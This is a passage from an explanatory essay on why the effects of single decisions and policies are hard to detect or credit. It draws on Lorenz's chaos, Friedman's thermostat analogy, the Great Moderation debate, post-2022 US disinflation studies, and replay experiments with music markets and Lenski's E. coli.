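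The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave the best-known account of this difference in *Predictability* (1972), a talk about whether a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. He pointed out that if one flap can cause a tornado, another can just as well prevent one, and so can the flaps of millions of other butterflies. He proposed that over the years such tiny disturbances don't change how often tornadoes occur, and at most change the order of weather events.

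In the computer simulations Lorenz described, small errors in the broad weather pattern doubled about every three days. A disturbance a thousandth the size of the usual difference between two weather patterns would need ten doublings to grow that large, which would take about a month, or somewhat longer because growth slows as the error gets larger. After that, the disturbed and undisturbed atmospheres are like two unrelated draws from the same climate.

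Suppose that a tornado strikes a certain county on 1% of spring days. If the two atmospheres are unrelated by then, the chances for a given day are:

tornado only with the flap: 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99%

tornado only without the flap: 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.99%

On about 2% of days, the flap changes whether a tornado strikes, but its average effect is zero. If a tornado does strike, there is a 99% chance that the day would have been calm without the flap. This chance, called the probability of necessity, is also high for almost every other flap that month, so it is a poor basis for giving credit.

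An act *influences* an outcome if the outcome would have been different without it. It *steers* the outcome if it shifts the probabilities in a direction that someone could know. Policies are useful to the extent that they steer outcomes. Steering is possible even in a chaotic system. The tilt of the Earth reliably makes July warmer than January in Texas, although nobody can forecast the weather for a particular July day a year ahead.

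### How fast an effect fades

In many systems, a push fades instead of growing. Suppose some measure of a country's prosperity follows this rule, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1:

level this year = 0.9 × level last year + noise

A one-off push of 1 leaves 0.9 after a year, 0.81 after two years and 0.9²⁰ = 0.12 after 20. Meanwhile, new noise arrives every year. Starting from a known level, the standard deviation of the level after h years is:

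spread = √((1 − 0.81ʰ) / 0.19)

To detect the push, a researcher would need many histories with it and equally many without it. With n histories in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is the spread times √(2/n). For the effect to be twice its standard error, each group needs:

n = 8 × (spread / effect)²

The table also shows the effect of a standing policy that adds 1 every year:

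| Years later | Effect of a one-off push | Spread | Histories needed per group to detect the push | Effect of adding 1 every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.00 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 1.85 | 80 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 2.15 | 300 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 2.28 | 2,800 | 8.8 |
| 40 | 0.015 | 2.29 | 190,000 | 9.9 |

Detecting the push's effect after 20 years by comparing outcomes would take about 2,800 histories, and a country has only one. The standing policy is much easier to detect. Its effect is almost four times the spread, so even a single pair of histories, one with the policy and one without, would usually show the difference. But nearly half of that effect of 8.8 comes from the last five years of the policy, and only 0.14 comes from the first year. The minister who took the first step can therefore claim very little of the large effect that a government achieves by following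 a good rule for 20 years.

Someone who wants to credit a single old decision therefore needs evidence that its effect persisted. Persistence is difficult to estimate from one country's records. With 50 years of data from this model, the standard error would be about 0.06, so a researcher could easily estimate persistence at 0.85 or 0.95 instead of 0.9. The predicted effect of the push after 20 years would be 0.04 with the lower estimate and 0.36 with the higher one, a ninefold difference.

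The effects of some decisions, such as one that fixes a border or a constitution, may not fade at all. If persistence were exactly 1, the whole push would remain after 20 years. The noise would also accumulate, giving a spread of 4.5. Detecting the push would then take 160 histories per group, which is far fewer than 2,800 but still more than the historical record contains.

### Friedman's thermostat

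A standing policy that responds to events can be very effective and leave almost no sign of it in the records. Imagine a house where each litre of oil burned raises the temperature by two degrees, and a perfect thermostat keeps it at 20:

| | Outside temperature | Oil burned (litres) | Inside temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Tuesday | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Wednesday | 0 | 10 | 20 |

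Without the oil, the house would have been freezing on Wednesday. But someone who compared oil use with the inside temperature would find that burning twice as much oil made no difference. They would also find that people burn more oil when it is cold outside, and might conclude that burning oil cools the weather.

The thermostat does not have to be perfect. Suppose a central bank forecasts each disturbance to inflation and offsets exactly what it forecasts:

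inflation = target + disturbance − forecast of the disturbance

Only the forecast error remains. If the bank uses its information as well as possible, its errors are unrelated to its forecasts, since it could otherwise use the relationship to improve those forecasts. Inflation is then uncorrelated with the bank's actions, even though it still varies.

The example is named after the American economist Milton Friedman. In *The Fed's Thermostat* (2003), he compared US inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature in a room without a thermostat, and inflation afterwards to the temperature in a room with a reasonably good one. According to his figures, the velocity of money, which is how often people spend each dollar, rose sharply for most of the 1990s, and the Federal Reserve held money supply growth to 3.2% a year. When velocity then fell, the Fed raised money growth to 7.5%. Inflation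 stayed fairly low and steady throughout, so a simple comparison would suggest that more than doubling money growth has little effect on prices.

McLeay and Tenreyro's *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve* describes a similar problem with the Phillips curve, the theory that inflation rises when output is high. A central bank that cares about both inflation and output tries to raise inflation when output is low. This creates a negative correlation between inflation and output, which hides the positive correlation the theory predicts.

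*When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2013) shows that the difficulty affects control systems in general, including the many in living things and societies. Variables with a strong causal connection can have a correlation indistinguishable from zero, and variables with no direct connection can have a very high one. Many methods for discovering causes from data assume *faithfulness*, roughly, that variables are uncorrelated only if there is no causal connection between them. For the birth control pills discussed earlier, this assumption would fail only if two effects happened to cancel, whereas a control system works by making effects cancel.

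To measure the oil's effect, a researcher needs days when the thermostat failed or someone adjusted it for reasons unrelated to the weather. A perfect controller provides no such days because it always does the same thing in the same situation, so positivity fails. For the same reason, the better a government runs its policy, the less researchers can learn about the policy's effects from the government's own records.

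A steady temperature also has another possible explanation, which is that the weather was mild.

### Good policy or good luck after 1984

In the mid-1980s, the US economy became much steadier, a change economists call the Great Moderation. *Has the Business Cycle Changed and Why?* (Stock and Watson, 2002) reports that the standard deviation of annual growth was 2.7% from 1960 to 1983 and 1.6% from 1984 to 2001. Federal Reserve History's *The Great Moderation* lists three common explanations: better policy, good luck, and changes in the structure of the economy, such as the shift from manufacturing to services.

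The case for policy starts with how the Federal Reserve responded to inflation. Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler argued in 2000 that the Fed raised interest rates by less than the rise in inflation before 1979, and by more afterwards. In one set of figures based on their work, the response to each extra point of inflation was 0.83 points before 1979 and 2.15 points after. If inflation rose by four points, interest rates would eventually rise by 3.3 points under the old rule, so borrowing would become cheaper after allowing for inflation. That would encourage spending and push prices up further. Under the new rule, rates would rise by 8.6 points and borrowing would become much more expensive.

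Friedman also credited policy, but not mainly Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve for most of the period. Central banks in New Zealand, Britain, Canada, Sweden and Australia improved at about the same time, so he thought the cause was that many of them had adopted a better theory of inflation. The comparison is good evidence against crediting one chairman but weaker evidence for the theory, because calmer world markets would also have helped all these countries at once.

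The luck explanation is that the economy suffered smaller shocks. Stock and Watson attributed 20–30% of the fall in volatility to better policy and another 20–30% to identifiable luck (milder shocks to productivity and commodity prices). They attributed the remaining 40–60% to unknown forms of luck, which appeared only as smaller forecast errors. *Recent U.S. Macroeconomic Stability* (Ahmed, Levin and Wilson, 2004) also found that smaller unexplained disturbances accounted for much of the fall in output volatility.

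These conclusions depend on how economists tell luck from policy. The standard method is a vector autoregression (VAR), a set of equations that predicts each variable, such as inflation, output or the interest rate, from the recent values of all of them. If the equations stay the same and the forecast errors shrink, economists usually conclude that the shocks became smaller, but a change in policy can have the same effect. For example, if a central bank starts to offset 40% of every shock in the quarter when it arrives, the forecast errors will shrink by 40% even though the shocks are as large as before. An economist who saw only the errors would wrongly attribute the improvement to luck.

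Benati and Surico (2009), in *VAR Analysis and the Great Moderation*, tested whether this could happen in a more realistic model. They fitted a small model of the US economy in which the Federal Reserve's rule improved after 1979 and everything else, including the size of the shocks, stayed the same. They then applied the standard method to this artificial economy.

The method pointed to luck. In an earlier version of the paper, Benati and Surico report that the variance of the forecast errors fell from 1.15 to 0.97 for inflation and from 1.32 to 0.98 for the output gap, which is the difference between actual and sustainable output. They also tried the usual test of policy, which is to put the old interest-rate equation into the VAR for the later period and calculate how volatile the economy would have been. Since they had built the model, they knew the right answer:

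| Standard deviation of | With the new policy | With the old policy (true) | With the old policy (VAR estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 1.68 | 1.65 | 1.19 |
| Inflation | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.10 |
| Output gap | 1.88 | 2.17 | 1.92 |

According to the VAR, going back to the old policy would have made inflation slightly steadier. This estimate is wrong because changing the rule also changes the other equations and the forecast errors, as the Lucas critique predicts. The true differences in the table are fairly small because they leave out self-fulfilling expectations, which were possible under the old rule. When Benati and Surico included them, the standard deviation of inflation under the old policy was 7.65.

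Canova (2006), in *You can use VARs for structural analyses*, blamed the design of the experiment, which he knew from an earlier draft. He argued that the VAR left out expected inflation, which has an influence of its own under the old rule, and that the simulated samples were short. When he simulated a central bank that responded only to past inflation and output, the VAR usually detected the change of policy, given enough data. Benati and Surico replied that the figures in the table come from the model's exact properties, so short samples cannot explain them. They added that a method's success in a hypothetical economy does not show that it works in the real one.

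The same reply limits their own result. Their model shows that better policy could have produced the evidence for luck, but they assumed that it did, so the model is not evidence that it did. The model weakens some parts of the case for luck more than others. Researchers can check independently whether oil prices became steadier, but the "unknown" luck in Stock and Watson's estimate consists entirely of smaller forecast errors, which better policy could also produce.

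*Is the Great Moderation Over?* (2009) reports that output shrank at an annual rate of roughly 6% in the last quarter of 2008 and again in the first quarter of 2009. This suggests that output had been steady earlier at least partly because there was no large financial shock. It does not show how much worse the recession would have been under the old policy.

### The fall in inflation after 2022

Economists are having a similar argument about the years after the pandemic. The Federal Reserve raised its interest rate from about 0.1% in early 2022 to 5.4% in mid-2023, and US inflation fell by about five percentage points from its peak. Supply chains were recovering at the same time, and the effects of government stimulus were wearing off.

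Najjar and Shapiro (2025), in the San Francisco Fed's *Does Monetary Policy Tightening Reduce Inflation?*, attribute most of the fall in inflation to policy. They measured how inflation had responded to unexpected rises in interest rates, using two series with 35 such dates each, and applied the results to the whole rate increase of 2022 and 2023. They estimate that without that increase, core inflation, which excludes food and energy, would have averaged about three percentage points higher between 2022 and 2024.

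This estimate extrapolates far beyond the evidence, because the researchers measured the effect of quarter-point surprises and applied it to a rise 21 times as large, much of which people expected. They also compared that rise with an extreme policy of keeping interest rates close to zero through the worst inflation in decades. The effect would be smaller if the comparison were with a slower series of increases.

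Ferguson and Storm, in *Good Policy or Good Luck?*, compared several methods and concluded that the Federal Reserve could plausibly claim credit for at most 20–40% of the fall in inflation. If inflation fell by five percentage points, that would be at most one to two points.

Najjar and Shapiro also separate inflation due to demand from inflation due to supply, because interest rates should work mainly through demand. They find that the demand-driven part fell by more than two points in the 18 months after September 2022, more than after any of the five earlier attempts to reduce inflation since 1969. But by the same measure, supply accounted for most of the fall in inflation in the early 1980s, which people often credit to the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker.

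In *Sign Restrictions and Supply-demand Decompositions of Inflation*, Read (2026) examines how much data can reveal about the split of inflation between supply and demand. Such splits rest on the idea that a rise in demand pushes prices and quantities up together, while a fall in supply pushes prices up and quantities down. Read took a published model that attributed slightly less than half of the unexpected inflation of mid-2022 to supply, and worked out every split consistent with this idea and the data. Supply could account for anywhere from 0.2 to 7.3 of the 7.7 points of unexpected inflation. The published figure depended on an extra assumption that narrowed this range to a single split.

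The range is so wide because unexpected changes in prices and output had a correlation of only about 0.23. When the correlation is very strong, the method gives a narrow range. For food that farms both produce and consume, the correlation is −0.98, and Read could attribute between 23.9 and 25.1 percentage points of the 28.4% inflation of March 2022 to supply. But in most of the 136 spending categories, the correlation was more like that of the economy as a whole. Read's result concerns what caused inflation to rise, not how policy affected its fall, but it is still a reason to give less weight to arguments that use a similar split to isolate the effect of policy.

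*Deep-π\** (2026) uses a neural network to estimate the trend in inflation, and finds that after the pandemic the trend moved mainly with indicators of demand and monetary conditions. Prices, including energy prices, contributed at most 0.7 points to a rise of about five points. This appears to contradict Read, but the paper warns that the groups of indicators do not correspond to separate causes. Employment, for example, depends on both the supply of labour and the demand for it.

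Timing is another kind of evidence. *Exploring Monetary Policy Shocks with Large-Scale Bayesian VARs* (2025) finds that a rise in interest rates has its greatest effect on the prices of energy and core goods within three to six months, but a significant effect on services only after 12 to 18 months. Inflation after 2022 fell in that order. Recovering supply chains would also have lowered the price of goods first, so the order fits both explanations.

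Even comparisons of many episodes can mislead researchers when policy responds to the outcome. *Successful vs. Failed Disinflations* (2026) covers more than 100 attempts to reduce inflation in OECD countries, and finds that real interest rates were lower in the successful attempts than in the failed ones. This doesn't show that low rates reduce inflation, because central banks may have kept rates high in response to persistent inflation, just as a house with a thermostat burns the most oil on the coldest days.

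### Running history more than once

In a few settings, researchers can run the same process several times from the same starting point and compare the results. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), using a website where 14,341 people could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. They randomly assigned visitors either to an independent group, who saw only the names of the songs and bands, or to one of eight "worlds", where visitors also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads.

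Different songs became hits in different worlds. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. "Lockdown" ranked 26th by that measure, but it came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. Since the songs and starting conditions were the same and chance decided who entered each world, the results must have diverged because of chance differences in early visitors' choices, which later visitors copied.

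In all eight worlds, though, downloads were more unequally divided among the songs than in the independent group. The experiment had two versions, and success was more unequal in the one that listed songs in order of popularity. Showing people the download counts therefore made success more unequal without consistently favouring any particular song. Someone who saw only a world in which "Lockdown" succeeded could have found convincing reasons to think its success was inevitable.

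Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, later gave such a market a single push by reversing the songs' displayed popularity partway through, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. The whole study had 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered. The effect of the push therefore lasted longer for some songs than for others, which a single average figure like 0.9 would not show.

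The American biologist Richard Lenski has run a much longer experiment. In 1988, he founded 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor and gave them identical food. Every day, his laboratory moves 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows for six to seven generations. Every 500 generations, the laboratory freezes a sample, which it can later revive.

All 12 populations evolved to grow faster in their flasks. The flasks also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations, none of the populations could use it, but by generation 31,500 one of them could.

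The cause may have been a very rare mutation that could have occurred in any of the populations at any time, or an earlier change may have made the ability easier to evolve. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population of Escherichia coli*, tested these explanations by reviving frozen bacteria from different points in that population's past and letting them evolve again. In three sets of replays, with 72, 340 and 2,800 cultures, bacteria that could use citrate appeared 4, 5 and 8 times respectively, always in cultures that started from generation 20,000 or later.

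The researchers concluded that some mutation before generation 20,000 had made the later step more likely. Chance still played a large part in which replays succeeded, since only 17 of the 3,212 did. Nobody could have separated the effect of the earlier mutation from chance by looking at the original population alone.

The environment also mattered. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection Requires citT and dctA*, grew *E. coli* in conditions that strongly favoured using citrate and obtained 46 independent citrate-using strains, some within as few as 12 generations. The evolution of citrate use looked like a rare accident under Lenski's feeding policy but was close to routine under this one. Replays show how much chance matters under the conditions being repeated, and chance can matter more or less under a different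 policy.

When runs with the same starting point and policy diverge, the cause is chance or an unrecorded difference. If changing the policy or the starting point shifts the results by more than this divergence, the researcher has measured the effect of that change.

### When history runs only once

Nobody can freeze a country or the atmosphere and revive it later, so weather researchers use simulations, running the same model twice with slightly different starting points. They can trust a model's forecasts for the next few days because they have checked thousands of them. But an economist with a 20-year model has had only four separate 20-year periods since the Second World War to check it against.

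Researchers can also use data from other countries to estimate what would have happened without a policy. In *Tempting FAIT*, Duncan, Martínez García and Miller (2025) studied the Federal Reserve's decision in August 2020 to let inflation temporarily exceed its 2% target. They used a *synthetic control*, which is a weighted mixture of comparison cases chosen to follow the real case closely before the change. Suppose that a mixture of 60% of country A and 40% of country B had matched US inflation for years. If inflation then rose to 5% in A and 4% in B, the mixture would predict 4.6% for the United States, and actual inflation of 5.6% would suggest an effect of one percentage point. Duncan and colleagues estimated that the decision temporarily raised headline inflation by one percentage point and core inflation by half a point. The main risk in such a comparison is that something else that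 set the United States apart at the time, such as its unusually large pandemic spending, caused some of the difference.

Using more countries adds limited precision because they share many of the same shocks. NBER's *Post-Pandemic Disinflation in the Historical Context* describes a study by Kristin Forbes, Jongrim Ha and M. Ayhan Kose of interest-rate policy in 24 advanced economies since 1970. If the correlation between each pair of countries' inflation rates were 0.5, the average of 24 countries would be about as precise as the average of two unrelated ones. Comparing the countries with one another removes the shocks they share, and comparisons around leaders' deaths partly do the same by using many countries and dates. But comparing countries also removes the effect of any policy they all adopted together, such as the better theory of inflation that Friedman credited.

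Often the most practical way to estimate a single decision's long-run effect is to measure the effect soon afterwards, when it is still large, and estimate separately how quickly such effects fade. In the model with a persistence of 0.9, 50 years of records from 24 unrelated countries would reduce the standard error of the persistence estimate from 0.06 to about 0.013. The predicted effect of a push after 20 years would then typically lie between 0.09 and 0.16, and no one would have to observe 2,800 histories. This works only if effects fade in the same way everywhere and keep fading at the same rate. It would miss a delayed effect like that of the bacteria's early mutation, which prepared the way for using citrate more than 10,000 generations before any of them could do so.
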